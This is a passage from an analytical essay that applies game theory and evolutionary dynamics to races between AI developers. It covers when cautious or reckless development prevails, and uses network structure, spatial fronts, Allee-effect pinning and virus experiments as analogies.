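Selection depends only on how developers perform relative to one another, so a risk that affects them all equally doesn't change which ones survive. A company's directors can also consider whether a disaster happens at all, so the shared risk can still affect their decisions.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied rational developers of this kind. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, and the developer with the loosest limits determines the risk of a catastrophe for all. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. It does better by loosening its limits until it matches the most reckless, so in equilibrium all the developers choose the same level. (An equilibrium is a set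 of choices that no developer can improve on by changing its own.)

It follows that complete recklessness is always an equilibrium. There may be safer ones too, if the developer keenest to win would lose more from the added risk than it would gain by breaking away. Polborn works out the risk in the safest equilibrium for a case where the danger rises in proportion to how loose the limits are:

risk = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + v/N)/(av)]

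Here N is the number of developers, v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and a measures how decisive a technological advantage is. Suppose there are two developers and v = 0.1. With a = 3, a developer whose limits are 10% looser than its rival's is 1.3 times as likely as its rival to win, and the formula gives a risk of about 7%. With a = 30, it is 17 times as likely to win, and the risk is 42%. If an advantage is decisive enough, complete recklessness becomes the only equilibrium, however little the developers value winning.

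More competition reduces the danger in this model, whereas in the model of Han and colleagues it increased the danger. With five developers, the two risks fall to about 4% and 32%. A developer that loosens its limits slightly is less likely to change who wins when there are five competitors than when there are two, but a catastrophe is just as bad for it. The risk is highest with two developers, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) later found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

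Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on rational competitors. Suppose a powerful system costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of causing a disaster in which everyone loses 200. If there is no disaster, whoever deploys it first gains 100. Deploying first then has an expected value of 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and coming second has an expected value of −100. So each developer would rather deploy than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if nobody did. If everyone lost 400 in the disaster, the expected values would be −160 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 40.

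Cautious developers may even have a stronger reason to race. A developer that fears disaster and trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's will race harder the worse the disaster would be. If it believes its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 50%, deploying first is better by 70 when a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and by 90 when the loss would be 400. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium".

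But Tan's result assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), waiting can change what the rival does. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can keep its development level with safety research and can see what the other is doing.

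The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings disaster closer. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits rise twice as fast with its own progress as they fall with its rival's. If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Above 1, both firms pacing is an equilibrium, and both always racing no longer is. Between 0.5 and 1, either can be an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it races too. If the rival will also slow down, the leader earns more by pacing than by racing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable models until release.

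Some developers have said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In most of the dilemma zone, a developer would cut corners even if all its rivals were safe. If the two executives meant what they said, their companies have different incentives from that developer, and the obstacle is that neither can be sure the others would stop. But the question was hypothetical, and their answers didn't commit them to anything.

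Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two states are nearly level and think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with losing, both race. If they think it would do enough harm, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these two levels of harm, each may pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain, because pausing becomes worthwhile even if a catastrophe would be less harmful.

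### If the winner does not take everything

Critics question the size of that advantage more than any other assumption. In their review, Han, Leibo and colleagues concede that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, although several AI systems may coexist and serve different customers, as open and proprietary ones already do. They also fault the models for leaving out users, whose trust affects how quickly a product spreads. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain.

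Safe developers do better in the short race when the runner-up gets part of the prize. If the winner takes three-quarters and the runner-up keeps the rest, then with s = 1.5, safety becomes stable at a private risk of 0.56 instead of 0.67. More importantly, unsafe work stops being stable once the risk exceeds 0.67. Above that level, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns 0.25 instead of nothing, which is more than the unsafe developers earn against one another, so caution can spread from a single developer.

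The original payoffs also put safe developers at a disadvantage because when an unsafe winner has an accident and loses the prize, its safe rival still gets nothing. If the prize instead went to the rival, provided it had no accident of its own, a safe developer would earn p against an unsafe one. Two unsafe developers would earn s(1 − p²)/2 each, because at least one of them avoids an accident with probability 1 − p². With s = 1.5, a lone safe developer could invade an unsafe population once the risk exceeded about 0.54. Between 0.54 and 0.67, each strategy could invade the other, so they would coexist. Above 0.67, safe developers would take over from any starting share. For a safe developer to get the prize this way, the accident would have to happen while it was still in the race and leave it unharmed.

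## How large the cautious share must be

In the short race, safe and unsafe development are both stable once private risk exceeds 1 − 1/(2s). Which of them takes over then depends on how many developers are safe at the start. Let x be that share, and suppose that developers meet their rivals at random. Payoffs are again in units of B/W, and k = (1 − p)s is what an unsafe developer expects to earn against a safe one. The average payoffs are

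safe: x/2

unsafe: xk + (1 − x)k/2 = k(1 + x)/2

and they are equal when

x* = k / (1 − k)

This is the required cautious share. When the actual share is higher, cautious developers do better than expansionist ones and caution spreads until everyone is safe, but when it is lower, caution shrinks until nobody is. With s = 1.5, the required share depends heavily on private risk.

| Private risk p | Unsafe developers' advantage when nearly all are unsafe (k/2) | Safe developers' advantage when nearly all are safe (1/2 − k) | Required cautious share |
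|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.35 | 18% |

The two middle columns show why a small rise in risk sharply lowers the required share of safe developers. At the tipping point, the ratio of safe to unsafe developers equals the unsafe developers' advantage divided by the safe developers' advantage. Raising the risk from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the unsafe developers' advantage by a third and quadruples the safe developers' advantage, which was close to zero, so the ratio falls from 4.5 to 0.75. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the required share by nearly six points just above the stability threshold of 0.67, and by about two points near 0.9.

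Nobody can measure the private risk of AI development to within ten percentage points. A regulator who knew only that it was between 0.7 and 0.9 could narrow the required share only to between 18% and 82%. The required share also depends on how much faster unsafe developers are than safe ones. At a risk of 0.8, it is 43% if they are 1.5 times as fast, 67% if they are twice as fast, and 100% if they are 2.5 times as fast.

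When k exceeds 1/2, no share is large enough. At a risk of 0.6, the formula gives a required share of 150%. A safe developer earns at most 1/2, when all its rivals are safe, while a lone unsafe developer earns k. Safe developers therefore earn less than unsafe ones in every possible mix. Recruiting more cautious developers can delay the decline, but stopping it requires changing the payoffs. If the runner-up kept a quarter of the prize, for example, a cautious share of 50% would be enough at a risk of 0.6.

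The long race is even more sensitive to risk. With the round payoffs used earlier and no chance of exposure, the required share falls from 83% at a risk of 0.6 to 38% at 0.65 and zero at 0.7, where caution can spread from any starting point. An increase in risk of only 12 percentage points separates the level at which no share is enough from the level at which any share is.

### Five or six laboratories

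These percentages assume a large population. With only a few laboratories, it matters that none of them competes against itself. If i out of N laboratories are safe, each safe one has i − 1 safe rivals, while each unsafe one has i. Caution then pays better only if

k < (i − 1) / (i + N − 1)

The table gives the smallest number of safe laboratories for which this holds when they race in pairs and s = 1.5.

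| Private risk p | Large population | Five laboratories | Six laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 82% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.8 | 43% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2 | 3 |

At a risk of 0.7, caution is stable in a large population but not among five laboratories. If four are safe and one is not, each safe laboratory loses to one of its four rivals and averages 0.375, while the unsafe one earns 0.45. Part of the unsafe laboratory's advantage comes from lowering its rivals' average, which a lone unsafe developer would hardly affect in a large population.

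Whether this matters depends on how laboratories decide. A laboratory that copies its most successful rival would compare 0.45 with 0.375 and drop its safeguards. It would keep them if it instead compared 0.45 with the 0.50 it could earn if everybody stayed safe. A small industry is therefore more fragile if its members imitate successful rivals than if they calculate their own payoffs.

A single cautious laboratory among unsafe ones is below the required share by definition, but it might still take over by luck. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) worked out when selection favours such a newcomer. In their model, one member reproduces at each step, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member. A newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to its fitness takes over with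 probability 1/N, where N is the population size. Selection favours a newcomer whose chance is higher than that.

They found that in a large population, when payoffs have only a slight effect on fitness, selection favours the newcomer if x* is below one third, a result known as the one-third law. It follows from the formula for the chance of a takeover, which compares the two strategies' payoffs at every stage from one newcomer to N − 1. The first stage's comparison appears in N − 1 terms of the formula and the last stage's in only one, so the early stages count for more. Averaged with these weights, the newcomers' share of the population is one third. Under the law, selection therefore favours cautious newcomers if caution has the higher payoff against a mix of one-third safe and two-thirds unsafe rivals. In the short race it does if k is below 1/4, which for s = 1.5 means a private risk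 above 0.83.

Nowak and colleagues also give an exact condition for any population size. For the payoffs of the short race, it simplifies to

x* < (N − 2) / (3N)

With five laboratories, the limit is one fifth instead of one third, and the private risk has to exceed 0.89. With six, the limit is two ninths and the risk has to exceed 0.88. Small populations have the same effect outside AI races. "Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations" gives the example of tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move as a conditionally safe developer does, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. By the paper's formula, selection favours tit-for-tat in a large population if games last more than 3 rounds on average, but they must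 last more than 5.5 rounds with five players and more than 10.5 with three, because in a very small population a player that helps its partner is helping a large part of its competition.

A newcomer that selection "favours" will still usually fail. When payoffs matter only slightly, it has a little more than a 20% chance of taking over in a group of five laboratories. If payoffs matter a lot, its prospects are much worse. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that under strong selection the condition for stability becomes the same as in an infinite population, where a rare cautious developer loses. In the 100-round race with a private risk of 0.9, a lone safe developer earns about 7.5 less per round than its rivals. With β = 1 in the imitation rule, a rival would copy it in about one of every 1,800 comparisons between them.

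Selection on laboratories may be weak enough for the one-third law to apply. The law is fairly robust to the details of copying, and *Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists several models in which it holds, along with some exceptions. But *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that it can break down in a growing population, such as an industry that new firms are entering. For five or six laboratories, the counts in the table are a better guide than the law, because an industry this small may go through at most one takeover, and average odds can't predict how a single takeover will turn out.

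### When cautious developers mostly meet one another

The analysis so far has assumed that cautious and unsafe developers are equally likely to face a cautious rival. Assortment means that developers meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) call it the essential feature of any mechanism that promotes cooperation. Reciprocity also creates assortment, because players who copy each other's moves end up mostly cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

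Suppose that with probability r a developer's rival follows the same strategy as it does, and that otherwise the rival is a random member of the population. Setting the payoffs equal again gives

x* = (k − r) / [(1 − r)(1 − k)]

| Private risk p | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 82% | 71% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 32% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

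Modest assortment makes a large difference. Safe developers more often share a prize they would otherwise lose, and unsafe ones more often compete with each other, which halves their earnings. Once r reaches k, caution can spread from any starting share.

For companies, assortment would have to come from the markets in which they compete. If hospitals bought only from suppliers that passed demanding safety tests, the firms selling to hospitals would mostly face other cautious firms. This works when developers can win prizes one market at a time, but not when they all pursue the same prize, such as artificial general intelligence, because two cautious laboratories can't stop a third from competing with them.

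### Neighbours

Assortment can also arise without anybody choosing partners, if developers compete with and copy only a few neighbours. A strategy then spreads locally, and its users end up next to one another. This effect goes by the name of network reciprocity. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied a population in which each cooperator pays a cost c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. Defectors pay nothing and give nothing. From time to time a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. If each individual has n neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

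b/c > n

An act that lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and raises a neighbour's by 5 can therefore spread among individuals with four neighbours but not among those with six. This is because a cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector. The cooperator gains b from that neighbour but loses c for each of its n neighbours. The rule assumes weak selection and a population much larger than n.

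The required ratio also depends on how strategies spread. If individuals compare themselves with their neighbours and either imitate one or stay as they are, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the ratio must exceed n + 2. If a fit individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because only individuals on the boundary between cooperators and defectors affect the outcome, and the cooperators there always do worse.

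Safe development in the short race is a different game, because safe developers do well against one another once private risk is high. The paper's supplement gives conditions that hold for any payoffs, so we can apply them to the race. In a large population that mixes at random, selection favours a lone safe developer when private risk is above 0.83. If each developer has four neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.73 when neighbours compete for empty places, 0.75 under imitation, and 0.80 when reproduction comes first. Having few neighbours helps safe developers in all three cases, but how much it helps depends on details that nobody knows for AI developers.

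If five laboratories all compete with one another, each has the other four as neighbours, so cautious laboratories cannot benefit from clustering together. Network reciprocity is more relevant to thousands of companies that build products on AI models, or to large populations of AI agents. Their ties may also differ in strength, which Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) account for in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* by replacing the number of neighbours with an "effective degree". A company with fifty rivals that competes seriously with only three could have a low effective degree.

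Local structure can also work against restraint. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, describes a counterexample that he and Michael Doebeli published that year. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each wants the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. If getting home is worth b and the digging costs c, the payoffs are

- b − c/2 each if both dig;
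- b − c for a driver who digs alone, and b for the one who stays in the car;
- nothing if neither digs.

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. When players meet at random, diggers and shirkers therefore coexist, with diggers making up 1 − c/(2b − c) of the population. If b is 3 and c is 2, that is half. On a grid where players meet only their neighbours, the share of diggers tends to be lower, and if c is high enough, they die out. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive on a grid by forming compact clusters, whose members gain more from one another than they lose at the edges. In the snowdrift game, players do better when they differ from their neighbours. In EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of simulations, cooperators therefore form thin filaments instead, on square, triangular and hexagonal grids.

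Some AI races are like this, such as the one where a safe runner-up gets the prize if the unsafe winner has an accident. With a private risk of 0.6 and random meetings, about 55% of developers in that race end up safe. Splitting the developers into small neighbourhoods might lower that share, so a policy that helps caution in a winner-takes-all race could harm it in one where a safe runner-up can still get the prize.

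### Well-connected developers

*Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places the race model of Han and colleagues on networks. Each developer races its neighbours and sometimes copies the strategy of one with a higher total payoff. The simulations included only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe. On a square grid of 1,024 developers, the results were nearly the same as when developers met at random, whether each had four neighbours or eight.

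The copying rule may explain this. A developer compares itself with one neighbour at a time, so only the payoffs on the boundary between safe and unsafe groups matter. The same is true in the version of Ohtsuki and colleagues' model where reproduction comes first. Under their formulas for that version, the threshold for risk dominance stays at 0.78 however few neighbours each developer has.

Results were very different in networks where most developers have only a few links and a handful, the hubs, have a great many. Cimpeanu and colleagues built such networks with 1,000 developers and an average of four links each, as on the grid. Unsafe development became less common at almost every combination of speed and risk, especially in networks where a developer's neighbours also tend to be neighbours of each other. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. In long races, however, unsafe work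 sometimes persisted at risks where safety would have been better for everyone.

The payoffs suggest why hubs help. Hubs earn more in total than their neighbours, so others tend to copy them, and a hub's payoff then depends on how well its strategy does against itself. At a private risk of 0.5, where k = 0.75, an unsafe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 37.5, but only 18.75 once they have all copied it. A safe hub with 50 neighbours earns 25 once they have copied it.

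Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In the short race, at a risk of 0.5, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs, and much less as they moved on to developers with fewer links. In the long race, converting the largest hub alone, 0.1% of the population, made everyone safe in most runs. When developers met at random, making 10% of them permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

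The result for the single hub partly reflects how the simulation works. Developers change strategy only by copying others, never at random. One permanently safe developer therefore prevents the population from ever becoming entirely unsafe, but if every developer becomes safe, the population stays that way because there is no unsafe developer left to copy. In a real industry, a new firm could reintroduce unsafe development at any time.

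More seriously, the benefit of uneven networks almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links. A hub then earns no more than anyone else, so its neighbours have no special reason to copy it. Whether uneven networks would help in AI therefore depends on whether firms imitate the rival with the highest total profit or the one with the highest profit per market. Large laboratories attract attention because of their size, but entering more markets requires more staff and computing power.

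Research on simpler games also suggests that well-connected players have more influence on whether cooperation spreads. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that under weak selection a lone cooperator is more likely to take over if it has more neighbours. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* reports that cooperation needs a smaller ratio of benefit to cost when well-connected players change strategy less often than others. A leading laboratory that is slow to abandon its safeguards could therefore help caution more than x* implies, because x* counts every developer equally. A leading laboratory firmly committed to speed would presumably have a similar effect against caution.

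A study of computer security found a larger effect of local structure than Cimpeanu and colleagues did on their grid. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, published in July, let AI-assisted agents choose whether to attack others and whether to defend themselves. Attacking a defended target stops paying when the chance of blocking an attack exceeds

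1 − (cost of an attack / gain from a successful one)

If an attack costs 0.4 and a success brings 1, the defence has to block more than 60% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable. When 100 agents met at random, attackers and defenders coexisted over a wide range of costs and defences. On a grid of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each, the boundaries between outcomes were sharp, and agents that defended themselves without attacking dominated over a much larger range of those values. Defenders formed clusters, and attackers survived only along the edges until they switched to the strategy of their more successful neighbours.

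Bashir and colleagues say that the grid did not change the condition under which attacks are worthwhile, only how quickly defenders took over. Some of the contrast may come from other differences between the two setups. Their model averages payoffs over all opponents when agents meet at random but adds them up over four neighbours on the grid, so the same difference per encounter can influence copying up to four times as much on the grid. The grid also held 100 times as many agents, which reduces the effect of chance. Both differences would sharpen the boundaries even if defenders gained nothing from being neighbours.

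## How the boundary between cautious and expansionist groups moves

When developers mainly compete with and copy their neighbours, cautious and expansionist groups form in separate regions and compete along the boundary between them. Mathematicians call such a moving boundary a front. The front's direction determines which side takes over, and its speed determines how long the losing side has. The required cautious share does not reliably predict the direction or the speed, because a group that is a small minority overall can be a large majority in its own region.

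### What space stands for

In the models, space is a line or a flat surface, and a strategy spreads across it by many short steps in random directions, as ink spreads through still water. None of the spaces where AI developers compete fits this description exactly.

| Who competes | What a place is | How a strategy spreads | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | A market or jurisdiction | Firms enter, and local firms copy them | A firm can launch in dozens of countries on one day |
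| States | Territory | Control and influence cross borders | Governments choose where to expand |
| AI agents | A machine or network | Agents copy themselves | Most connected machines are within easy reach of one another |
| Settlers in space | A planet | Settlers travel | Most of the territory is unclaimed |

The comparison fits states best and software worst. A company that sells over the internet, or an agent that can copy itself to any connected machine, faces so few barriers that the earlier models, in which everyone meets everyone, describe it better. Location starts to matter when something keeps places apart, such as licensing rules, export controls or a network with no outside connection.

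### When expansion always pays

In the growth example, expansionists grow 25% a year and cautious developers 20%, whatever the mix of the two. Let r be the expansionists' local growth advantage, ln(1.25/1.20), or about 0.041 a year, and let D be the rate at which strategies spread through space, measured in area per unit of time. (Earlier, r stood for assortment and D for the risk of a shared disaster.) If D is 50 square kilometres a year, a strategy typically moves about 10 km along any given direction in a year.

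In 1937, the statistician Ronald Fisher and, independently, Andrei Kolmogorov and two colleagues showed that a few expansionists who start in one place produce a front that moves at

speed = 2√(rD)

The formula comes from the leading edge of the front, where expansionists are still so rare that nothing slows their growth. If their share at the edge falls off with distance z as e<sup>−az</sup>, growth and spread together move the front forward at a speed of r/a + Da. A gradual decline makes the first term large and a steep one makes the second large, so the speed is lowest in between, at a = √(r/D), where it equals 2√(rD). A front that starts from a compact group settles at this minimum speed.

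In the example, the front advances about 2.9 km a year. Its speed is proportional to the square root of the growth advantage, so quadrupling the advantage would only double the speed.

Distance can therefore give a cautious group much more time than a head start does in a mixed population. Suppose expansionists begin with 1 km at the end of a strip 10,000 km long. If everyone mixed freely, they would hold half of all resources after about 226 years. If they had to advance along the strip, they would need about 1,750 years. Doubling the length of the strip adds only 17 years if everyone mixes, but it doubles the time if expansionists have to advance along it.

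Nothing in this model stops the front, though. A single expansionist that jumps far ahead of the front, as a firm entering a distant market might, starts a new front where it lands. Frequent long jumps would bring the timescale back towards that of the mixed population.

### When both strategies are stable

The boundary moves differently when each strategy does best among its own kind, as in the short race when private risk is high. A lone expansionist then fails anywhere among cautious developers, so expansionists can advance only from a region they already hold.

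Hutson and Vickers (1992), in *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's*, analysed this case for a game between two evolutionarily stable strategies. They proved, under a technical condition that their simulations suggest is unnecessary, that a travelling front can replace one stable strategy with the other. If both strategies spread at the same rate, their result gives the speed of the cautious side as

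speed = √(rD/2) × (1 − 2x*)

Here x* is the required cautious share, and a negative speed means that the boundary moves toward the cautious groups. The rate r is now the advantage of safe developers when nearly everyone is safe plus the advantage of unsafe developers when nearly everyone is unsafe.

At a private risk of 0.9, with s = 1.5, those advantages are 0.35 and 0.075, so r is 0.425 and x* is about 0.18. If payoffs translate directly into yearly growth rates and D is again 50, √(rD/2) is about 3.26 and 1 − 2x* is about 0.65. The cautious groups advance at the product of the two, about 2.1 km a year.

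The cautious side advances only if x* is below one half. Across the front, the local mix ranges from all cautious to all expansionist. Caution gains wherever its local share is above x* and loses wherever it is below. The cautious side advances when the total gains over all the mixes exceed the total losses, and the difference between them is proportional to 1 − 2x*.

This is the same condition as risk dominance, which in the short race requires a private risk above 0.78. The condition matters sooner when the two groups occupy separate areas. At a private risk of 0.7, a safe majority in a large mixed population would lose only through an unlikely run of luck, but a boundary between the groups would move about 1.7 km into the safe side's territory every year without any luck involved.

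Risk dominance doesn't always predict which strategy wins. In *Travelling waves for games in economics and biology*, Hofbauer, Hutson and Vickers (1997) constructed games between players in different roles where it fails, because strategy A can drive out B, and B can drive out C, without A driving out C. A contest between laboratories and regulators, who have different options, might be such a game.

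Hutson and Vickers also examined what happens when one strategy spreads faster than the other. One might expect this to help the faster one, but it does the reverse. Write A<sub>C</sub> and A<sub>X</sub> for the advantages that caution and expansion each have among their own kind, and D<sub>C</sub> and D<sub>X</sub> for their rates of spread. Caution advances when, approximately,

A<sub>C</sub> / A<sub>X</sub> > (D<sub>C</sub> / D<sub>X</sub>)<sup>0.61</sup>

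If expansionists spread twice as fast as cautious developers, caution advances whenever x* is below 60%, rather than 50%, and the private risk needed for caution to advance falls from 0.78 to 0.75. Developers that spread quickly keep moving from the region where their strategy is common to places where it does badly. Hutson and Vickers concluded that good strategies combine large payoffs with little movement.

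This result applies only to territory that is already full. Hutson and Vickers pointed out that mobility is an asset in unoccupied territory, at least at first. The result also assumes that movement is random, whereas firms head for places where they expect to do well. *Spatial Pattern Dynamics due to the Fitness Gradient Flux in Evolutionary Games* (2012) adds movement towards higher payoffs to the model and reports strikingly different results, although travelling fronts still occur.

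A front can also be hard to recognise from inside. In one of Hutson and Vickers's simulations, the losing strategy became more common in an area when the winning strategy first arrived, then collapsed. They warned that "short-term observations do not always indicate the eventual winner."

### How large a cautious region must be

Real regions have curved boundaries, and this works against small ones. A developer on the edge of a round cautious patch has more expansionist territory around it than cautious territory. In two dimensions, this slows the patch's growth by about D/R, where R is its radius:

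growth of the radius ≈ speed of a flat front − D/R

The patch shrinks if its radius is smaller than D divided by the speed of a flat front. When x* is 0.18, the critical radius is 50/2.1, or about 24 km. A patch with a 20 km radius shrinks, although everyone in it is cautious and a flat front would advance. A patch with a 50 km radius grows, at first by about 1.1 km a year. The estimate is rough because the boundary in this case is about 67 km wide, measured from where the cautious share is 90% to where it is 10%.

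The same calculation works for expansionists when they are the ones advancing.

| Private risk p | Required cautious share | Movement of a flat front | Critical radius of the advancing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No share is enough | Expansion advances 4.5 km a year | None |
| 0.7 | 82% | Expansion advances 1.7 km a year | 30 km |
| 0.8 | 43% | Caution advances 0.4 km a year | 118 km |
| 0.9 | 18% | Caution advances 2.1 km a year | 24 km |

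A group's concentration can therefore matter more than its size. The patch with a radius of 50 km would cover less than 1% of a region of a million square kilometres. Its members can eventually take over the whole region if they are together in that patch, but they would disappear if they were scattered evenly, because their share would be far below the required 18%.

Expansionists can use the same advantage. At a private risk of 0.7, cautious developers who made up 90% of a mixed population would drive out the expansionists. But if the expansionists, still 10% of the population, held one compact territory well above the critical size, they would spread until no cautious developers were left. A cautious majority in this position would need to prevent expansionists from gathering in one place, such as a single jurisdiction with lax rules.

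At a risk of 0.8, caution has such a slight advantage that a cautious region needs a radius of more than 100 km to benefit from it. As the risk falls towards 0.78, this critical radius grows without limit.

### Gaps that stop a front

On a uniform surface, a flat front stands still only if x* is exactly one half, which would be a coincidence. Yet many species have stable borders with habitable land on the other side. *Allee Effects, Invasion Pinning, and Species' Borders* (Keitt, Lewis and Holt, 2001) offers an explanation that depends on the landscape being broken into patches.

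They considered species with an Allee effect, whose populations grow poorly when they are sparse, for example because animals can't find mates. If the effect is strong, a population shrinks when its density is below some threshold. That threshold plays the same role as x*, and their equation for population density has the same form as the one for the cautious share.

In the model, a fraction d of each patch's population moves to each neighbouring patch per unit of time. Migrants who enter a nearly empty neighbouring patch are below the threshold there, so their numbers dwindle. If too few arrive to offset this decline, the patch stays almost empty however long the migration continues, and the front is pinned.

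For developers, the patches could be countries that differ only in which group got there first. Keitt and colleagues derived a threshold rate of movement below which pinning is certain. For the short race, this threshold is about 0.3% a year at a private risk of 0.9 and 1.3% at a risk of 0.8, though pinning can also occur at somewhat higher rates. So caution could be the better strategy in every country and still fail to spread across a border, because too few cautious firms enter at once.

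Whether a gap fills also depends on its size. In one simulation, the threshold was a quarter of a patch's capacity, and 2% of each population moved to each neighbour per unit of time. A single empty patch between occupied ones filled. Two adjacent empty patches also filled, but took much longer. Three stayed empty permanently, because the middle one received almost nobody.

Keitt and colleagues then scattered occupied patches at random over a grid. The species did not spread when it occupied less than about 11% of the grid, but just above that level it took over the whole grid. They warned that an introduced pest could appear harmless through many small introductions and then suddenly spread everywhere. A regulator who watched isolated expansionist firms fail in one market after another could likewise wrongly conclude that such firms pose no threat.

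A temporary change can also have a permanent effect. If conditions improve for a while, a pinned population may expand and keep the new territory after conditions return to normal. Similarly, a few years of strong demand for safe products could permanently establish cautious developers in new markets, and a few years of panic about a rival could do the same for expansionist developers.

Keitt and colleagues had suggestive evidence from nature. Outbreaks of western tussock moths stayed within small areas, although the shrubs they eat grew beyond those areas. Bird species that people released in larger numbers in New Zealand ended up with larger ranges there. Other explanations are possible in both cases, and the bird study's tentative explanation was competition between species.

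Pinning, where the boundary stalls, protects cautious groups only if expansion must pass a threshold to succeed. *Invasions in heterogeneous habitats in the presence of advection* (2012) compares fronts with and without such a threshold in a landscape that alternates between good and bad stretches. A front with a threshold stops once the bad stretches exceed a critical length, however long the good ones are, while a front without one slows down but keeps moving. If expansion is always advantageous, a single expansionist firm that gets past a bad stretch is enough to continue the spread.

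A government may be able to create such a threshold. *Propagation and blocking in a two-patch reaction-diffusion model* (2021) describes a population that spreads freely through one habitat but can be blocked at the border of another where it has an Allee effect. According to the paper, management measures can produce this effect, as can the landscape. In the short race, a jurisdiction that raised private risk within its borders from 0.6 to 0.8 would have a similar effect. Expansionists that reached the border would no longer benefit from being rare on the other side, and cautious groups would have the advantage there.

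An invader may also be able to avoid the threshold. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025) analyses a species whose members keep a favourable density at the edge of their range by moving the edge forward or back. This removes the Allee effect, and the species invades with consistent success. A company could do the equivalent by entering one new market at a time in strength and withdrawing from any market where its presence had become too thin. Both cautious and expansionist companies could use this strategy.

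### Viruses that exhaust their hosts

Experiments with microbes can test whether space favours restraint, because a researcher can follow thousands of generations in a career. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) describe one such experiment in *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen 'tragedy of the commons'*. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in large networks of small, separate populations, and moved samples between them. In some networks samples went only to nearby populations, while in others they could go to any population.

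Two types of virus emerged, rapacious and prudent. Rapacious viruses won when the two types shared hosts, but prudent viruses were more productive when alone. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious viruses dominated when it was unrestricted. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues later traced the rapacious behaviour to mutations in a single gene, rI (*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, 2010). The rapacious viruses entered and left their hosts quickly but produced less, because they soon wiped out the bacteria they depended on.

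A virus that overuses its bacterial hosts is at a disadvantage when it can only spread nearby, because it is more likely to land where its own relatives have already killed the bacteria. If it can travel anywhere, it leaves the exhausted population behind and reaches fresh hosts. *Are parasites “prudent” in space?* expresses this disadvantage as an extra term in the parasite's fitness, which measures local competition for hosts and vanishes when the population is fully mixed.

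A simple calculation shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose that expansion raises a group's growth by g but does damage that would lower growth by L. A fraction q of the damage falls only on the group itself, and the rest falls on everybody equally. The part that everybody bears cancels out, so expansion pays only if

g > qL

If expansion adds 5 percentage points of growth and does 20 points of damage, a group stops benefiting from it once more than a quarter of the damage falls on the group itself. Local overuse therefore acts like the private risk in the race model, while damage that spreads everywhere acts like the shared risk, which deterred no one in that model.

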